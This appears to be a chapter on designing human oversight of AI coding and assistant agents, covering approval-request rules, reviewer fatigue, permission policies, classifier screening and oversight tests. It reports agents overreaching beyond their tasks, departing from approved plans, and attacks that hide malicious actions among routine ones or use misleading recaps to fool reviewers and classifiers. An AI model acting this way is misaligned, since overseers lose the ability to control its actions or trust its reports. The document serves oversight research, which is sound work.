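Here *μ* is the background rate, *α* is how much a new mistake adds to the rate, *t* is the time since that mistake and *h* is how long its effect takes to halve. The person's checking effort, *e*, runs from 0 to 1 and weakens the effect of past mistakes. Suppose the background rate is 0.6 mistakes an hour, each mistake adds 2.4, and the effect halves every ten minutes. After one mistake the rate is 3 an hour. If another follows ten minutes later, the rate reaches 4.2. Checking at half effort would cut this to 2.4. Even without checking, the rate would be almost back to 0.6 after an hour with no new mistakes.

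The full model includes two types of mistake, false beliefs about the project and invalid actions, and each can lead to the other. Work happens in one of two modes: either the person directs the project with AI help and decides how much to check, or the agent works alone. A program learns by trial and error in a simulation how urgently to switch between them, though it does not set the exact moment. It balances the quality of the project against the demands on the person's time, the risk of instability and a penalty for each handover, which discourages the yo-yo effect. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which the model does not include.

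If an agent has recently made several mistakes close together, it can be worth continuing to check its work even after the project seems fine again. For example, if the agent has made two mistakes in ten minutes, the programmer should not turn off approval requests as soon as the tests pass. Delegating again becomes more attractive the longer the agent works without another mistake.

Records of real agents offer some evidence that mistakes cluster. Yan and colleagues fitted their model to coding sessions from five software projects and tested it on 78 other sessions, which contained 52 mistakes. Taking earlier mistakes into account improved the predictions, both in these sessions and in a separate set of 950 test runs. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, and the labels for the coding mistakes were provisional. Mistakes may also cluster because one part of a task is hard, without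 one mistake causing the next.

The evidence on when to switch comes only from the simulation. The learned rule scored better than leaving the agent in control throughout (−93.6 against −98.1) and better than keeping the person in control (−94.7 against −96.0, from a different starting point). But the best division of work depended heavily on the assumptions. When the agent started in control, the person's share of the time rose from 0.9% to 73.6% as the researchers tripled how strongly mistakes led to more mistakes. The person's share fell from 76.0% to 13.7% as they raised the fixed cost of the person's time by two-thirds. A company would need good estimates of both values before using the model to set a policy.

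The model also assumes that the person learns of each mistake immediately and that checking works. It leaves out approval fatigue, and its handover penalty is the same whether the person has been away for five minutes or a week. A programmer who comes back to a half-finished database change has far more to catch up on after a week. If the penalty rose with time away, the model might produce shorter periods of delegation and different times for taking back control.

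## Deciding which actions need approval and what to show

An agent that sometimes acts alone and sometimes asks for approval needs a way to decide which actions to ask about. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) treats this decision as a comparison of expected values. The comparison gives a simple rule for approval requests, but the rule depends on how well people review the requests, which depends partly on what the requests show.

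### Act, ask or do nothing

Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability *p* that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked them, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Each option has one value if the person wants an appointment and another if they don't, so its expected value is

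*p* × value if wanted + (1 − *p*) × value if unwanted.

LookOut should choose the option with the highest expected value. The table gives some invented values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Option | Person wants an appointment | Person doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing if *p* is below 29%, ask if it is between 29% and 89%, and act if it is above 89%. The thresholds depend on the person's attention. If the person is absorbed in other work, a needless question might be worth only 0.6, which narrows the range for asking to between 44% and 86%. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with a long message before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with long messages.

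### A rule for approval requests

The programmer has already told the coding agent what they want, so the main uncertainty is whether a command will do damage. Suppose a command has probability *p* of being harmful and would then cause a loss *L*, measured in minutes of repair work. The programmer catches a share *d* of harmful commands, and each request costs *c* minutes of their time. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c*, because the programmer misses some harmful commands and spends time on the request. Asking is therefore better when

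*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a harmful command causes a loss of 1,000 minutes, a request takes 0.25 minutes, and the reviewer catches 17% of harmful commands, about what Anthropic's testers managed early in their sessions. If a command has a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful, asking prevents an average loss of 0.17 minutes, which is less than the request takes, so the agent should not ask. If the chance is one in 50, asking prevents an average loss of 3.4 minutes, so the agent should ask. Asking starts to save time when the chance of harm is above about one in 680.

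A perfect reviewer would move the break-even point to one in 4,000. Under the rule, a careless reviewer therefore gets fewer requests, which saves time but doesn't make the commands that run without approval any safer. Asking doesn't make the riskier command safe either, because the programmer would miss 83% of the harmful ones, leaving an expected loss of 16.6 minutes per command. Unless running the command is worth about 17 minutes of work, the agent should find a safer method or not run it.

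The rule doesn't account for good commands that people wrongly refuse or for the time the agent spends waiting. It also needs estimates of *p* and *L*, and people may reasonably disagree about them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a language model to imitate three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Each labelled 125 agent actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Most of the actions were chosen to be difficult. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Real reviewers may differ more or less than these did, but a single correct threshold for everyone seems unlikely.

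### Requests compete for attention

The rule applies to one request at a time, but an extra request can lower the catch rate for all the others. Suppose the agent runs 40 commands in an hour. Two each have a 2% chance of being harmful, and the other 38 each have a 0.1% chance. The table uses the same illustrative loss and cost as before. Its last row uses a catch rate of 5%, the rate Anthropic's testers achieved after 50 or more prompts.

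| Policy | Catch rate | Average loss prevented | Time spent on requests | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the two riskier commands | 17% | 6.8 min | 0.5 min | 6.3 min |
| Ask about all forty | 17% | 13.3 min | 10 min | 3.3 min |
| Ask about all forty | 5% | 3.9 min | 10 min | −6.1 min |

If the catch rate falls to 5%, asking about every command prevents less harm than asking about only the two riskier ones, even before counting the programmer's time. A request that lowers the catch rate for those two commands by just one percentage point adds 0.4 minutes of expected loss, more than the 0.25 minutes it takes to answer.

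Turan explored the same effect in a simulation. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes for the first 25 requests, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system asked about every action, 57% of dangerous actions got through. That share was lowest, at 42%, when the system asked about roughly 64% of all actions. An attacker could also exploit the fatigue by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time if the system asked about most routine actions, but never if it asked about only a quarter of them. As Turan acknowledges, these results follow from the assumed pattern of fatigue, so they are not evidence that people tire in this way.

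According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. Designers can reduce the number of approval requests in several ways, and each leaves a different gap in oversight.

### Approving a plan

An agent can ask for approval once, before it starts, by presenting a plan. People can often judge a plan more easily than a shell command, and Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) experiment, people could also add steps, rewrite them, or split a step that contained too much. The agent then turned each main step into a specific action and filled in the details.

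Those details can matter more than the plan. "Refresh the test data" is a sensible step, but not if the agent fills in the address of the live database. The agent may also depart from the plan. In one common design, one component writes the plan and a second carries it out, but nothing forces the second to follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls this mismatch a gap between declaration and execution, and uses a verifier to check whether the agent kept to the structure of its plan.

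Checking whether the agent's actions follow the approved plan could make plan approval more useful, because the agent could work without interruption while it followed the plan and ask for approval again when it departed from it. But the check would not help if the plan were harmful or too vague to rule anything out.

### Delegating by preset plays

A play is a preset routine for reaching a goal. For example, a play for repairing a failing test might let the agent read logs and edit one folder, require it to run the tests, and make it stop with a draft for review. The programmer chooses the play and can add restrictions, such as putting the refund code off limits. The agent decides how to do the work within those limits.

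In experiments, plays reduced workload even in unpredictable conditions and in situations they weren't designed for, according to the National Academies. Their effect on awareness is still an open question. The committee suspects that people who use plays may be slower to notice when a task needs their help, because they can queue up more tasks at once.

When the committee wrote in 2022, designers had not yet combined plays with AI based on deep learning. Companies now do something similar with coding agents. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, agents follow standard routines from research to implementation and stop only when they need information they cannot find. Vorwerck (2026) reports this in *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, but the account includes no measurements of workload or awareness. A play limits an agent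 only if software enforces its boundaries. If the play is only written instructions, the agent may depart from it, as it might from a plan.

### Rules written in advance

People can also decide beforehand which kinds of action the agent may take. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports a preregistered experiment from August 2026 on how well this works. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

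One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Arrangement | People | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Time on requests and rules |
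|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| AI model screens actions | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action. It also blocked about 15 points less than the group with AI screening, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not reliably save time over approving every action when the time spent writing them was included.

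The rules had little effect because most of them postponed the decision until the assistant asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. This group approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action.

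Part of that gap could come from selection, because people who strongly objected to an action may have banned it and so never seen the request. But selection cannot explain why the group blocked less overall, since that figure includes the actions stopped by its "never" rules. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this.

Some of the overreach was also fairly welcome. Even in the group that approved every action, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The comparison between groups still holds because everyone supervised the same assistant. Later recruits all joined the group with rules, which weakened the random assignment, but the result was similar among the 94 participants recruited before that change.

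The experiment gives little support to the idea that people review better when they get fewer requests. The AI model sent participants all seven overreaching actions and only three others, yet they approved 46% of the overreaching actions, so sending the right actions to a person is not enough to prevent overreach. People who handled all 18 requests did no worse. Eighteen requests in one short session may be too few to cause fatigue, so the result does not rule out a benefit from fewer requests in longer work.

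Rules in plain language also need software to match them to the agent's tools. In a separate test of "never" rules, a classifier failed to block 14% of the tools in a banned category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The study also proposes two ideas that were not part of the experiment. Narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one colleague but not to strangers, might help people commit to a decision. For reversible actions, a countdown would give the user time to cancel.

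### Screening by an AI classifier

A classifier can check every action without fatigue and refer the few doubtful ones to a person. Claude Code's auto mode works roughly this way. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The classifier should never allow certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company.

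Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged all of the sessions, which came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

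This favours screening, but Anthropic did not assign users to either arrangement at random. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If blocked actions tend to trigger flags, the auto mode group would contain extra sessions in which the classifier had already prevented the harm, which would lower its percentage.

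Attackers can also look for actions that the classifier misses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the figure is a poor guide to the miss rate in ordinary work.

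#### Screening and awareness

Screening reduces the demand on people's attention by removing most of the interruptions that require it. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary. One of the engineer's agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three sets of code changes for review.

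Nobody in these accounts measured how well the engineers understood the work. Research on the out-of-the-loop problem suggests that they would understand it less than if they had done it themselves. It is harder to predict how their understanding would compare with that of engineers who approve every command. Programmers who approve commands by reflex learn little from them, so removing the requests may reduce their awareness less than it would for those who read each one carefully. Screening also frees time that programmers could spend reading the finished code, but they might just as naturally use it to run more agents.

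Screening can also give agents more authority than many developers want them to have. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work, and used the answers of 448 developers to infer the highest level of autonomy each would accept for particular tasks. At the median level, AI does the work but the result takes effect only after the developer explicitly approves it. About 74% of the 1,535 responses were at or below this level, 10% were at the level where AI decides and the developer can veto, and 16% were at full automation.

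Developers generally wanted only suggestions from AI for design, planning and work with other people. They accepted the most autonomy for testing, security and other quality work. They were less willing to let AI make decisions in tasks they saw as part of their professional identity, and more willing in mentally demanding tasks. Mistakes may also be hardest to catch in demanding work, so people's preferences are not always a good guide to where approval is most useful.

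These levels come from developers' free-text answers, which three language models classified and researchers spot-checked. All the developers worked for one company. Approving a result also differs from approving each command, so a developer who uses auto mode and reviews the code before merging it could still be within the median level, as long as none of the agent's commands has lasting effects before the review.

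### Showing consequences and reversibility

If a person must decide, a better request can raise the catch rate. In November 2026 work on consequence-oriented approval, Hossain and colleagues tested a display that shows how a proposed action relates to earlier ones. In the auditor example, the display shows that the report contains raw invoice rows, quotes the user's original restriction and links to the relevant log entries. It does not indicate whether the action breaks the restriction.

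The 20 people who used this display approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, compared with 32.5% for people given the same facts in a chronological log and 55% for those given a conventional prompt. It was uncertain whether organising the facts helped more than listing them in a log. After adjustment, the approval rate was about eight percentage points lower with the display than with the log, with a 95% interval from a 20-point reduction to a four-point increase.

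With the display, decisions took a median of 33 seconds, about five fewer than with the log but 17 more than with the conventional prompt. Workload was about as high as with the log. People approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the display (86%) than with the conventional prompt (92%). The display gave no advantage over the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, which is where people might need it most.

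The rule for asking can help decide when the extra reading is worthwhile. With the same illustrative loss of 1,000 minutes and the catch rates from this experiment, replacing the conventional prompt with the new display prevents another 6.2 minutes of expected loss for a command with a 2% chance of being harmful, and adds about 17 seconds of reading. For a command with a 0.1% chance, it prevents only about another 18 seconds of loss, barely more than the added reading time. Detailed requests are therefore best for risky actions. The real benefit is probably smaller, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe and people miss more when danger is rare.

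The display depends on software that records the agent's actual commands and tracks which files came from which data. Hossain and colleagues also let this software block actions without asking anyone. One agent then carried out an unsafe action in 6 of 120 runs with malicious instructions, down from 52. It completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. When records were incomplete, however, blocking every uncertain case cut the completion rate to 77%. It might be sensible for the software to block clear violations and ask a person about uncertain cases, noting what information is missing.

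#### Making mistakes reversible

Salerno and colleagues suggest that requests should show whether the user can recover from an action, and that irreversible actions should need a stronger warning or a second confirmation. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) sort actions into twelve classes, largely by reversibility. Drafting an email is fully reversible, merging code is partly reversible, and moving money is irreversible.

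In the rule for asking, reversibility reduces the loss *L*. If a backup lets the programmer undo a bad command in five minutes instead of 1,000, asking about a command with a 2% chance of harm prevents an average loss of one second, so the agent should act without asking. Making backups may therefore improve safety and reduce workload more than improving the request would. But this works only if someone notices the damage while the backup still exists, and a backup can't retrieve customers' records sent to an outside contractor.

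### Checkpoints and recaps

A request can also help a person catch up on what the agent has done. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied where an agent should pause during a long task so the user can check its progress. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, all ten succeed only about 35% of the time. Checking every step is slow, but if the user checks only at the end, they may have to search the whole history for the first mistake and wait while the agent repeats the work.

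Zhou and colleagues' model estimates the time people need to check a result and find a mistake, and the time the agent needs to redo its work. It then works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. They tested it with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents as they shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the model's checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. Most of the benefit came from tasks with early mistakes, where the checkpoints saved about 29% of the time. They made tasks with late mistakes slightly slower.

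Each check also took 38% less time because people had to consider only the most recent steps. This indirectly supports short, regular recaps. However, the experiment did not measure awareness, and six of each person's seven tasks contained a mistake. The model also assumes that people notice any mistake at a checkpoint. If they miss one, the model treats all the earlier work as correct, and later checks may never return to that work.

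A recap should come from a record of what happened, not from the agent's description. In a preliminary study with eight people, Zhou and colleagues found that the most frequent error was a mismatch between the agent's description and what happened. For example, one agent's activity list recorded a click on July 4th when the screen showed July 9th. Attackers could also target recaps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks using harmless-looking summaries to mislead reviewers. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which limits displays that rely on such reasoning.

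For a programmer returning to a half-finished database change, a useful recap would list the tables the agent had altered, the remaining steps, the state of the backup and what customers could currently see. When Claude Code returns to manual approval, the first request could likewise begin with the actions the classifier blocked and why, so that the user has that history when judging the next command. Such recaps would be easy to test.

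### Testing oversight

A company can test whether reviewers actually examine its approval requests and whether they understand enough to take over. Each test has a weakness, so using several is better.

| Test | What to measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Time between opening a request and answering it | A slow answer may mean that the person was distracted |
| Edits and refusals | Share of proposals that people change or refuse | A reliable agent gives people little to correct |
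| Planted errors | Share of harmless fake errors that people stop | Frequent fake errors may make people unusually watchful |
| Awareness probes | Answers about what the agent has done and will do next, scored against its logs | The questions may test memory more than understanding |
| Takeover drills | Time and mistakes in finishing or undoing interrupted work | People who expect a drill may prepare for it |

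Hsu and colleagues propose that financial companies use approval logs to classify their agents. An agent would count as working under human approval only if the logs showed that reviewers took time over requests and sometimes edited or refused them. If reviewers approved requests by reflex, the company would have to classify the agent at a higher level of autonomy, even if its settings required approval. This would stop companies from treating an approval button as proof of oversight.

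Hsu and colleagues also suggest occasionally inserting a wrong action and intercepting it before it can run. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors as well, because a missed one is direct evidence of poor review. They add that reviewers should not benefit from approving actions, and that companies should drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. Without these changes, planted errors may reveal careless review without removing its cause.

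Measuring a low catch rate takes many planted errors. If a programmer catches three of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 3% to 38%. Detecting a fall from 17% early in a session to 5% later would take roughly 100 planted errors at each stage. A company would therefore have to combine results from many people and spread the errors thinly enough that people do not come to expect them.

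Catching a planted error shows that someone read one request, but not that they understand the whole task. To test that understanding, the company needs awareness probes and takeover drills. Before a drill, it could randomly assign programmers to spend a week approving each command, using screening, or receiving only a daily recap. It could then stop the agent halfway through altering a copy of the payment database and ask each programmer to finish or undo the work. Comparing the groups' recovery times and mistakes would show how much useful awareness each arrangement had preserved.
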